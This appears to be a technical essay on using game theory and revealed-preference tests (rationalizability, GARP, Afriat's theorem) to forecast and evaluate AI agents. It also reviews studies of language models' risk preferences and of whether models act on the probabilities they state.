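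The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how little this leaves to predict. Each player again gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The game never ends, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1 by always defecting.

Suppose both agents follow the "grim trigger" plan, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. An agent that departs from the plan gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Following the plan gives 3, so the plan is an equilibrium. The same threat supports many other patterns of play.

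| Pattern, with permanent defection after any departure | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds, only player 2 in even rounds | 3.47 | 1.58 |
| Player 1 defects alone in odd rounds, player 2 in even rounds | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

In the lopsided pattern, player 2 has the most reason to deviate in even rounds, when it must cooperate while its opponent defects. Even then, staying with the pattern is worth 1.42 on average and defecting is worth 1, so player 2 stays.

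Each row is the only rationalizable outcome for some players whose beliefs are as close as we like to common knowledge of these payoffs. More generally, Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if players are patient enough, this is true of any pair of average payoffs that lies strictly inside the feasible range and gives each player more than it can secure alone. Economists had long known from the folk theorem that equilibria can produce all these averages, and they usually respond by choosing a refinement, such as the most efficient equilibrium. Weinstein and Yildiz call their version "unrefinable" because each of these averages is produced by players with nearby beliefs who have no other rationalizable plan.

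The proof again builds a chain of players. The first player has unusual beliefs about payoffs that make grim trigger its only rationalizable plan. The second assigns 99 per cent probability to the ordinary payoffs and an opponent like the first player, and 1 per cent to whatever the first player believes. In the likely case, grim trigger is a best response because it is an equilibrium plan. Always cooperating would do equally well in that case but worse in the unlikely one, so grim trigger is the second player's only rationalizable plan too. The same step yields each later player. Every player after the first expects cooperation with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

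A forecaster might reply that such doubts are too exotic, and insist that everyone knows the game is a repeated one, with a known discount factor and payoffs that add up over the rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz show that the result survives this restriction, with uncertainty only about the payoffs in a single round. They illustrate the method with a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice. Imagine a player who believes the following:

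- With probability 99 per cent, the payoffs are the ordinary ones and the opponent will defect first and then copy.
- With probability 1 per cent, each player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other does, and the opponent always cooperates.

Cooperating in round 1 induces the likely opponent to cooperate in round 2. The player can then defect and earn a total of 4 instead of 2. If the opponent defects in round 1, as expected, the player defects in round 2. If the opponent cooperates, the player concludes that the unlikely payoffs hold and cooperates again. Its only rationalizable plan is tit-for-tat. Two such players will cooperate in both rounds, although each gave this only a 1 per cent chance. An AI agent that is unsure how its work is scored could reason the same way and treat another agent's unexpected cooperation as evidence about its own score.

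The outcome surprises these players because tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that an outcome can be both uniquely rationalizable and expected by nearby players only if it is an equilibrium.

Bargaining is just as unpredictable. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar that loses value with each round of delay. If it loses 10 per cent of its value each round, the standard refinement predicts that the first proposer keeps about 53 cents and the other player accepts at once. But in another equilibrium, both players demand the whole dollar and reject every offer until round 7, when player 1 offers 10 cents and player 2 accepts. Weinstein and Yildiz show that any split in any round can be the only rationalizable outcome for players whose beliefs are close to those the model assumes.

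As in one-shot games, the result weakens if doubts must be improbable before anyone learns anything. Weinstein and Yildiz report that Sylvain Chassang and Satoru Takahashi studied payoff shocks of this kind that are independent from round to round, so players learn nothing about later payoffs from a move. An equilibrium is then robust if it is risk-dominant in each round when the value of future play is added to that round's payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating under grim trigger is worth 1.95 on average and defecting is worth 1.15, so cooperation passes this test. Cooperation is an equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 1/3 but passes the test only above 1/2. However, the forecaster needs grounds for assuming that the shocks are independent, and an AI agent's goals probably persist from one round to the next.

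Small doubts can also invalidate a prediction about long-run play. In standard models of reputation, a patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents can gain from their suspicion that it is committed to a fixed action. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, lets the opponents also doubt what produces the signals they observe. Even a vanishingly small, mistaken doubt that commitment explains those signals can eliminate the gain.

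### Beliefs after a surprise

Penta's solution assumes that players are rational throughout the game and that there is common belief in this at the start of play. Wang (2026) calls this solution weak rationalizability in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*. After a surprise, a player may believe anything about the others that is consistent with what it has seen and with the payoff information it never doubts.

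Strong rationalizability, which David Pearce and Pierpaolo Battigalli developed, restricts those later beliefs. A surprised player keeps believing that the others are rational as long as some rational plan could have led to what it saw. It also keeps believing, for as long as it can, that the others reason this way about their own opponents, and so on. Battigalli called this idea the "best rationalization principle", a name De Vito (2025) also uses in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*.

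*Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) uses a short game to distinguish the two concepts. An agent can stop or pass the move to a partner, who can then stop or pass it back. If the partner passes it back, the agent either stops or passes once more, and the game ends.

| How the game ends | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at once | 2 | 0 |
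| The agent passes, the partner stops | 0 | 0 |
| Both pass, the agent then stops | 2 | −1 |
| Both pass, the agent passes again | 1 | 1 |

A rational agent never passes twice, because stopping at its last turn gives it 2 instead of 1. Passing once and then stopping can be rational only if the agent is certain that the partner will pass.

Weak rationalizability rules out nothing more. The partner may initially be certain that the agent will stop at once. If the agent passes instead, the partner may conclude that the agent is irrational and will pass again. Passing would then earn the partner 1. An agent that expects the partner to reason this way and pass may therefore pass at its first move.

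Under strong rationalizability, the partner has to look for a rational explanation of the pass, and the only one is that the agent plans to stop at its next turn. The partner would then lose 1 by passing, so it stops. An agent that foresees this expects 0 from passing, so it stops at once. Strong rationalizability therefore predicts a single outcome, whereas weak rationalizability rules out only a second pass by the agent.

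De Vito studies a cautious variant, prudent rationalizability, in which players never rule out any plan of the others, and proves that it amounts to repeatedly deleting weakly dominated plans. In this game, a cautious agent stops at once without any reasoning about the partner, since passing never earns more than 2 and may earn less. But if the agent does pass, the partner may pass too, because no cautious plan would have the agent pass. Strong and prudent rationalizability therefore predict the same move for the agent but not for the partner.

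### Payoff states that matter only after a surprise

In a one-shot game, a payoff state that no player considers possible at any order has no effect on what they do. Wang points out that such a state can matter when play unfolds over time, because a surprised player may start to consider a state it had dismissed. Suppose everyone starts out certain of the payoffs in the table, certain that the others are, and so on, and the agent knows its own payoffs. The prediction still depends on which other states the partner could consider after a surprise.

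| Payoff states the partner could consider | Partner's moves under weak rationalizability | Partner's moves under strong rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one in the table | stop, pass | stop |
| Also one in which stopping at once pays the agent 1.5 | stop, pass | stop |
| Also one in which passing twice pays the agent 3 | stop, pass | stop, pass |

If passing twice might give the agent a payoff of 3, the partner can explain a first pass by supposing that it does. The partner then expects a second pass and passes too. An ordinary agent may pass because it hopes for this reaction, so strong rationalizability now excludes no more than weak rationalizability does.

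Wang drops the richness condition and allows any finite list of payoff states. The list stays fixed while beliefs about it vary at every order. Under these assumptions, strong rationalizability is a robust refinement. A forecaster who is unsure only whether the agent's payoff from stopping at once is 2 or 1.5 can therefore still predict that the partner will stop.

Under richness, strong rationalizability coincides with weak rationalizability. Every plan is then the best one in some payoff state, so a surprised player can find a rational explanation for any move. The structure theorem also holds, so no robust refinement can exclude more than weak rationalizability does, and strong rationalizability is robust.

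Wang also shows that the structure theorem holds exactly when every plan that is weakly rationalizable for some type is the only such plan for some type with the same private information. One of Wang's examples shows how an extra payoff state can first sharpen the robust prediction and then destroy it. An agent can opt out, which gives both players 2, or enter. If it enters, it chooses left or right, and its partner chooses left or right without seeing that choice. Both get 3 if they match. Otherwise the partner gets 0, and the agent gets ω if it chose left and −ω if it chose right. Everyone starts out certain that ω is 0, and the agent knows its true value.

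| Possible values of ω | Strongest robust prediction when ω is 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | The agent enters and chooses left; the partner chooses left |
| 0, 4 and −4 | None: the agent may opt out or enter and choose either side, and the partner may choose either |

If ω is 4, entering and choosing left is best for the agent whatever the partner does. A partner certain of facing such an agent chooses left, and an agent with ω equal to 0 that is certain of facing that partner also chooses left. Every such chain of beliefs leads to left unless ω can also be −4, which starts a chain leading to right. An agent that thinks the partner is equally likely to be on either chain expects only 1.5 from entering, so it opts out. Penta's richness condition fails here because opting out is never dominant, but the structure theorem still holds.

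A shared doubt can sometimes help the forecaster. Wang generalizes work by Penta and Zuazo-Garin on players who aren't sure whether others can observe their moves. Suppose two agents each choose a file format. If both choose A, the first agent gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. A mismatch gives both 0. If the choices are certainly simultaneous, either format is rationalizable. But suppose the second agent might be able to see the first agent's choice, and everyone knows that the reverse is impossible. A first agent that thinks the other is watching chooses A, and chains of doubt about each other's beliefs that start from this case lead both agents to A. The only robust prediction is then that both choose A, even if the choices are in fact simultaneous. For AI agents that share logs, a forecaster could check such an assumption by finding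 out which agents can read which logs.

### Disagreement about which payoffs are possible

Wang's result requires the players to agree on the list of payoff states. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin let players disagree about the list and about what others think is on it. Unlike ordinary beliefs, these views do not change when a player is surprised.

In their passing game, suppose the agent knows that stopping at once pays it 1.9, but also knows the partner is sure that everyone thinks it pays 2.1. Passing can never earn the agent more than 2, so the partner would consider a pass irrational whatever the agent believed about the partner's next move. After a pass, strong rationalizability puts no limit on what the partner expects next, so the partner may pass too. The agent can then stop and earn 2 instead of 1.9. An agent cannot gain from looking irrational like this when everyone agrees on the possible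 payoffs.

This happens however small the disagreement is, as long as one figure is above 2 and the other is below it. Strong rationalizability therefore allows three outcomes near a game in which it allows only one. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin confirm that strong rationalizability is robust to small changes in beliefs about a fixed list, so their finding is compatible with Wang's.

They also examine backward rationalizability, in which a surprised player can treat the surprise as a mistake but must expect rational play from then on. The partner therefore expects the agent to stop at its last turn, whatever came before, so the partner stops before then. Expecting this, the agent stops at once. This prediction still holds under small disagreements about the list. Under richness, backward rationalizability also excludes nothing that ordinary rationalizability allows.

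The example depends on a tie, since in the original game stopping at once gives the same payoff as the best result of passing. If stopping at once gave 1.5, the partner would still regard a pass as possibly rational after any disagreement smaller than 0.5, and strong rationalizability would still predict that the agent stops at once. A forecaster using strong rationalizability should therefore check how close the payoffs are to such a tie.

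### What one path of play can refute

Play can show that a prediction about plans is wrong only where it reveals those plans. According to De Vito, a player who sees a certain history learns only that the others are following plans that allow it. An outside observer learns no more. If the payoffs in the passing game are known and nobody doubts them, each possible record of play has the following consequences.

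| Observed play | Weak rationalizability | Strong rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at once | no conflict | no conflict |
| The agent passes, the partner stops | no conflict | the agent's pass conflicts |
| Both pass, the agent then stops | no conflict | both passes conflict |
| Both pass, the agent passes again | the agent's last move conflicts | every move conflicts |

Only the agent's second pass is evidence against its own rationality. If the agent passes once and then stops, this shows only that it did not expect its partner to reason as strong rationalizability requires.

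Under strong rationalizability, the most likely record is that the agent stops at once. This record is also the least informative because the partner never moves. Even a thousand such games can't test the prediction that the partner would have stopped, although the agent's reason for stopping depends on that prediction.

Threats are hard to observe for the same reason. Two agents that cooperate in all three rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma may be following grim trigger, tit-for-tat or a plan that always cooperates. The record shows only three of the seven choices in each agent's merged plan, so 16 of the 128 possible plans fit it. Cooperation in the last round is the one piece of evidence against rationality, because defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. But it counts as evidence only if the agent never doubts its own payoffs. The tit-for-tat players with the 1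 per cent doubt were rational, and they also cooperated in their last round.

Without a last round, even that evidence is missing. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight lies after round 10. An agent that earned nothing for ten rounds by cooperating with a defector could still average more than the 1 it can guarantee itself, if it earned about 2.9 per round from then on. The payoffs allow this, so ten rounds of exploitation do not refute a forecast that the agent's average will exceed 1.

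More runs reveal more of a plan if the opponent's moves vary. If an agent follows one fixed plan and treats every run as a fresh start, four runs show all seven choices in a three-round plan, with one run for each pair of moves the opponent can make in the first two rounds. A ten-round plan requires 512 runs.

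## Inferring an agent's payoffs and beliefs from its choices

Even 512 runs that revealed an agent's whole plan would not show what the agent was trying to achieve or what it expected. So far the forecaster has known or nearly known the agent's payoffs and used them to predict its choices. With another company's agent, the forecaster may have only the choices and must look for payoffs and beliefs that would make them rational. Without limits on those payoffs and beliefs, the forecaster can nearly always find some that fit, so the prediction that the agent will act rationally rules out almost nothing. The forecaster can rule out more by offering the agent varied options and controlling what changes from one choice to the next.

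### Knowing only which outcomes an agent prefers

Suppose an opponent moves left or right with equal probability, depending on information the agent can't see. The agent can bet on left, bet on right or play safe.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| bet on left | 10 | 0 |
| bet on right | 0 | 10 |
| safe | 4 | 4 |

An agent that maximises its average payoff should never play safe, which pays 4, because one of the two bets pays at least 5 on average whatever probability the agent gives to left. But if the agent maximises the average square root of its payoff, a payoff of 10 is worth about 3.16 and a payoff of 4 is worth 2. At even odds each bet is then worth about 1.58, so playing safe is best, and it remains best as long as the agent gives left a probability between about 37 and 63 per cent.

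An increasing transformation of payoffs, such as taking square roots, changes how much better one outcome is than another but not which is better. In *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, Ledyard (1986) studies games in which players have private information and every possibility has a positive prior probability. He proves that for any strategies that are not dominated, some increasing transformation of each player's payoffs makes those strategies an equilibrium. Ledyard concludes that equilibrium can explain almost any behavior.

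A forecaster who knows that an agent prefers more points to fewer, but not how much more it values 10 points than 4, can't treat playing safe as a sign of irrationality. The forecaster can rule out only actions that do worse than some other single action in every case that can arise. For example, a fourth action that gave 3 points whatever the opponent did would be worse than playing safe for any agent that prefers more points to fewer.

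The opening forecast, that the agent will not choose bottom, still holds because both deletions it relies on use only the ranking of payoffs. Rankings are also enough when the agent is certain what its opponent will do. An agent certain that its opponent will play left compares payoffs of 10, 0 and 4, and it bets on left under any increasing transformation of those payoffs.

### Unknown payoffs and unknown beliefs

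Watching the agent for longer doesn't help a forecaster who knows neither its payoffs nor its beliefs. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, illustrates this with an agent that decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Even if the agent carries it on every sunny day and leaves it at home on every rainy one, each choice could be the best one given its forecast. Its payoff could be 1 for having an umbrella in the rain or none in the sun, and 0 otherwise, and it could have expected rain with probability 3/4 before each sunny day and 1/4 before each rainy one.

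These forecasts are terrible, but they do not violate the laws of probability. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can produce exactly these forecasts if it starts with the right probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather. Zambrano proves that any sequence of actions can be explained in this way by some combination of payoffs and beliefs, as long as the environment has at least as many possible conditions as the agent has actions.

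Partial knowledge of the agent's beliefs may not change this. Suppose the forecaster learns that the agent considers the order of rainy and sunny days irrelevant. The agent may still be certain that the chance of rain is always 1/2. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 1/2, so every sequence of choices is optimal.

The theory again rules out some behavior if the agent also starts out uncertain about how often it rains and treats every frequency as possible. Its forecasts must then approach the frequency it observes. If it rains on 90 per cent of days, an agent that keeps switching between carrying and leaving the umbrella can be rational only if its payoffs make it indifferent between the two when the chance of rain is exactly 90 per cent. Those payoffs would have to match a frequency the agent did not know when it started.

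Measuring beliefs directly may not avoid the problem. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each give a claim a probability of 50 per cent, then read different articles about it, and all end up at 90 per cent. If the copies were right about how likely each kind of article was, this would violate Bayes' rule, because their beliefs after reading should still average about 50 per cent. But they may have expected half of the articles to be unfavorable and to bring them down to 10 per cent, when all the articles were favorable. In that case, each copy updated correctly but was wrong about what evidence it was likely to see.

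*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows how little Bayes' rule excludes when such mistakes are possible. With finitely many possibilities, it rules out only giving positive probability to something that previously had none. So if the agents initially give every possibility a positive probability, any distribution of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. This is true even though Molavi's analyst observes the beliefs of a large population without error and knows that everyone started out alike.

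Earlier theorems impose stricter conditions because they make further assumptions. The requirement that the average belief stay at 50 per cent assumes that agents know the true distribution of evidence. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv's weaker condition assumes only that agents know which kinds of evidence can occur. The example would still violate this condition, because it requires some copies to end up below 50 per cent if others end up above it.

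An experimenter can supply the missing knowledge. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent, then sees a favorable result from a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the agent should raise its probability to 80 per cent. If it says 60 per cent, it has made an error, unless it doubts the stated accuracy.

### Preferences of a system with several agents

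The forecaster may also be wrong about how many decision makers made a choice. Suppose a planning agent can submit draft B or hand the task to an editing agent, which then submits draft A or draft C. The planner prefers A to B and B to C, while the editor prefers C to A. Each knows the other's preferences, but an outsider sees only which draft is submitted.

| Drafts available | How the agents choose | Draft submitted |
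|---|---|---|
| A and B | The editor could submit only A, so the planner hands over | A |
| B and C | The editor could submit only C, so the planner submits B | B |
| A and C | The planner has to hand over, and the editor prefers C | C |
| A, B and C | The editor would submit C, so the planner submits B | B |

Together, the system's choices suggest that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No single ranking of the drafts can produce this pattern, yet both agents are rational. They reason by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then the choices that lead to it.

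Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function Is Backwards‐Induction Rationalizable*, prove that for any rule that picks one alternative from each set, there is a finite game whose backward-induction outcome matches the rule's pick from each set when the players can reach only the alternatives in that set. Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extends the theorem to choices with ties. Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extend it to random choices, which matters for language models because they often give different answers to the same question.

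A cycle in a system's outputs is therefore evidence that the system has no single stable ranking, but not that the agents inside it are irrational. A forecaster who can read the messages between the planner and the editor can test each agent separately.

### What varied budgets reveal

Zambrano, citing earlier work by Epstein, reports that an observer can refute expected utility only if the agent chooses from at least two sets of options while holding the same beliefs. Keeping beliefs the same is easier with a language model than with a person, because an experimenter can ask each question in a fresh session so that the model learns nothing from earlier ones.

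The simplest version of this approach involves no uncertainty. Suppose an agent has 10 credits a day to spend on computing hours and database searches, and values more of either. The prices change from Monday to Tuesday.

| | Price of an hour | Price of a search | Agent buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 hours, 4 searches | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 hours, 2 searches | 8 |

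On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had 2 credits left to buy more, so it must value Monday's bundle more highly. Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. No payoff function that increases with both goods can explain both choices.

The general rule is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to any other chosen bundle that the agent could have afforded at the time. Under GARP, if a chain of such comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, x must not have been cheaper than y when the agent chose y.

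Afriat's theorem, first proved by Sydney Afriat in 1967, shows that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. Another equivalent condition is that there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every choice i, such that

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ) for all i and j,

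where xᵢ is the bundle bought at prices pᵢ. We can read Uᵢ as the value of the bundle and λᵢ as the value of one more credit. In the example, the inequalities require Tuesday's value to be at least 2λ₁ below Monday's, and Monday's to be at least 2λ₂ below Tuesday's. That is impossible when both λs are positive.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends theorems of this kind for evaluating language models, because the test uses only the model's own answers and doesn't require knowing the correct ones. If a set of budget choices passes, the choices are consistent with maximising some utility function. But many utility functions usually fit the same choices, and Andrews stresses that a model can be perfectly consistent while pursuing terrible goals.

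Most researchers want to know how badly an agent fails as well as whether it fails. A common measure is the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI. A comparison counts only if the rejected bundle cost at most some fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The two days of purchases above have an index of 0.8. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, though drawing the prices at random avoids this. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, cite evidence that the index is very sensitive to experimental design, which makes comparisons between studies risky.

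People often fail the exact test. Aguiar and Kashaev applied it to an earlier experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.87. The theory was still a useful approximation for predicting choices. Training a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfied GARP reduced its error by 31 per cent when predicting these people's next choice and by 17 to 18 per cent over longer horizons.

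### Why the test weakens with many goods

A test of rationality is informative only if an irrational agent would probably fail it. In the two-day example, an agent fails only if, on both days, it spends at least two thirds of its credits on whichever good is more expensive that day. An agent that divided its credits at random would do this only one time in nine, so it would pass the test 89 per cent of the time.

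Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, study how this pass rate changes with the number of goods. One might expect a harder choice to produce more mistakes and therefore more violations. They prove the opposite for random choices. With a fixed number of observations and K goods,

share of possible behavior that satisfies GARP ≥ 1 − C · e^(−cK),

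where C counts the cycles that could link the observations and c is a positive number that depends on the prices. The result assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that relative prices continue to vary as the number of goods grows.

The reason is that a contradiction requires an unusual pattern of spending. Between Monday and Tuesday, one price doubled and the other halved, so the average ratio of new to old prices was 1.25. An agent that had divided its spending equally between the two goods on Monday would have needed 12.5 credits to buy the same bundle on Tuesday. The actual agent's Monday bundle was cheaper on Tuesday only because it had spent 80 per cent of its credits on searches, whose price then halved. Crawford and Tian prove that every cycle of contradictions contains at least one step like this, in which a bundle costs no more at the other prices even though those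 prices are higher on average.

With many goods, random spending rarely concentrates enough on particular goods for two choices to contradict each other, just as a large number of coin tosses rarely gives 80 per cent heads. Suppose half of the goods double in price and the rest halve. A random choice made before the change contradicts one made after it 11 per cent of the time with two goods, 2.1 per cent with ten and 0.4 per cent with twenty.

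Crawford and Tian find the same loss in simulations with prices that vary as much as in grocery data from 2,100 households. With ten observed choices, more than 90 per cent of random behavior passes the test once there are nine goods. Observing fifty choices helps only when there are few goods, and with twenty goods 95 per cent still passes. Reducing the variation in relative prices helps more. With 25 observed choices, halving the spread of prices raises the number of goods at which 90 per cent passes from 14 to 42.

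An extra assumption about preferences can restore much of the test's power. The forecaster could assume that the agent's preferences within a group of goods don't depend on what it has from other groups. An agent might, for example, compare search tools without considering how much computing it has bought. The forecaster can then apply GARP within each group as well as to all the goods together.

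| Assumption, with 24 goods and ten choices | Random behavior that passes |
|---|---|
| No groups | 99.96 per cent |
| Three groups of eight goods | at most 73 per cent |
| Six groups of four goods | at most 7 per cent |

An agent that fails this stronger test but passes GARP may still be rational, because the grouping may be wrong. The test gains power by adding an assumption about payoffs, as the forecaster did by excluding payoff states in the attack game.

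These percentages also depend on comparing the agent with one that chooses at random. The agent in the two-day example systematically spent 80 per cent of its credits on the more expensive good. With twenty goods, half of them expensive and half cheap each day, the same habit would produce contradictory choices just as surely as with two. So a forecaster who suspects a particular error can design budgets to expose it, even when there are many goods. But passing a general test with many goods is very weak evidence that an agent is rational.

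### Testing payoffs and beliefs together

Choices among bets can test whether an agent has one set of beliefs and one utility function. Suppose an agent can buy rain claims, which each pay 1 if it rains, and sun claims, which each pay 1 if it is sunny. When every claim costs 1 credit and the agent has 10 credits, it buys five of each type. When rain claims cost 2 credits, sun claims cost 1 and the agent has 30 credits, it buys 13 rain claims and 4 sun claims.

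These choices satisfy GARP, because the agent could not have afforded the later bundle with its first 10 credits. But an agent that has fixed beliefs and dislikes risk would not make them. If it bought equal amounts at equal prices, it would not hold more of the rain claim once that claim costs twice as much.

Andrews describes the general test, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Purchases pass the test exactly when some fixed belief and some increasing, concave utility function together explain all of them. With two choices between two claims, if the agent buys more of one claim and less of the other in the second choice than in the first, the claim it bought more of must have had a lower relative price in the second choice.

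The forecaster still doesn't need to know the agent's belief or utility function. Because prices vary while the belief stays fixed, this test can rule out some choices, whereas Zambrano's analyst could not rule out any. If the agent heard a weather forecast between the two purchases, its beliefs might have changed, and the contradiction would disappear.

### Revealed preferences of language models

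The first GARP tests of language models produced excellent scores. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in comparable experiments, though the problems involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. A result for one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model under another prompt.

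Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on simpler choices and varied the presentation more. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. Expected returns ranged from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent. The model had to answer with a single letter.

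For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the numerical scores, called logits, that the model gives to each possible next token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the score for token i and the temperature τ controls how random the answers are. Economists use the same formula to describe people who choose the option with the highest utility after adding a random error to each. For the five private models, most of the estimates came from asking each question repeatedly.

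The matching formula doesn't by itself show that a model has preferences, because we can write any set of positive probabilities in this form, including those of a model that always favors the first option. The scores for a single question also always form a consistent ranking. A model can fail only when we compare its answers to different questions, so Buchanan and Foster checked several conditions across questions.

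All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They also mostly avoided cycles. When they preferred portfolio a to b and b to c, all but Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred a to c in at least 95 per cent of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86 per cent. An agent that chose at random would pass each check half the time, so these checks have some power.

The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. The table shows seven of them. In the middle columns, a score of 1 means the change had no effect, and a score near 0 means it had a very large effect.

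| Model | Same portfolio offered as both A and B | Clearly worse third option added | Estimated risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |

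When both options were the same portfolio, most models almost always chose the same letter. Six of the seven models with public weights favored the first option. Replacing A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more than the letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.122 means those odds changed by a factor of about 15.

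Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by asking each question again with the portfolios swapped. Suppose a model favors option A, which is listed first, by 8 to 1, and still favors option A by 2 to 1 after the swap, when A is the other portfolio. These odds are consistent with a 2 to 1 preference for the original portfolio A combined with a 4 to 1 preference for the first position (4 × 2 = 8 and 4 ÷ 2 = 2). Without the swap, an experimenter would overstate the model's preference for that portfolio as 8 to 1.

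They then estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that the value of a portfolio is

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means the model dislikes risk. All twelve estimates were positive, and the largest was nearly four times the smallest.

Such differences can determine whether an action looks rational. Suppose the bets in the three-action game return 30 or 0 per cent at even odds, and playing safe returns 12 per cent. An agent that maximises expected return should never play safe. But with Ministral 3's estimated β of 0.011, a bet is worth about 10.1 and playing safe about 10.4, so the model should play safe. With any of the other eleven estimates, a bet is worth more. This example extrapolates from the study, whose portfolios all carried some risk.

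Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences is not. This seriously limits predictions of behavior in games, because Ledyard's theorem shows that rankings alone cannot rule out any undominated strategy. Forecasters need the strength of preferences to narrow the prediction further.

The study also covered only models that could not reason before answering, and its versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dated from 2024. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility in language models, but substantially fewer when models used more tokens for reasoning. Further training can also change the payoffs an experimenter infers, so an estimate for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow chosen levels of risk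 aversion and report that its choices matched them closely.

### Checking stated probabilities against actions

Language models readily state probabilities but may not act on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether they do that doesn't require the experimenter to know the model's payoffs.

The researchers show a model evidence about a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a condition. In a separate session, they show it the same evidence and ask it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then compare both answers with whether the patient actually has the condition, which the model is never told.

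If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, the model's action should give no further information about the true condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill, so the stated probability matches the overall rate. Suppose also that the model diagnoses the condition in 40 of these patients, of whom 24 are ill, and that only 6 of the other 60 are ill. The model's actions then separate patients with a 60 per cent risk from patients with a 10 per cent risk, so it has acted on information that its stated probabilities left out.

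The second requirement is that a model's choices should change in a consistent direction as its stated probability that the patient has the condition rises. The choices meet this requirement if, under some assignment of payoffs, they shift steadily toward actions that are worth relatively more when the condition is present. The experimenter therefore does not have to assume which actions the model considers better for an ill patient.

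Both requirements depend on the restriction that the agent's payoff may vary with its action and the patient's true condition, but not with the evidence it saw. Without this restriction, we could give the agent a payoff of 1 for whatever it did on seeing that evidence and 0 for anything else. Whatever the agent did would then be optimal under any belief, so no action could conflict with a stated probability. In the example, we could say that the model believes the risk is 30 per cent for everyone but gets a higher payoff from diagnosing patients who have certain test results.

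Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation can distinguish this agent from one with better information than it reports. They choose to count anything in the agent's decisions that helps predict the patient's condition as part of its beliefs. This seems reasonable, because a supposed taste for certain test results that happens to pick out the ill patients affects the agent's decisions in the same way as a belief about who is ill.

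They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's action contained information that its stated probability did not.

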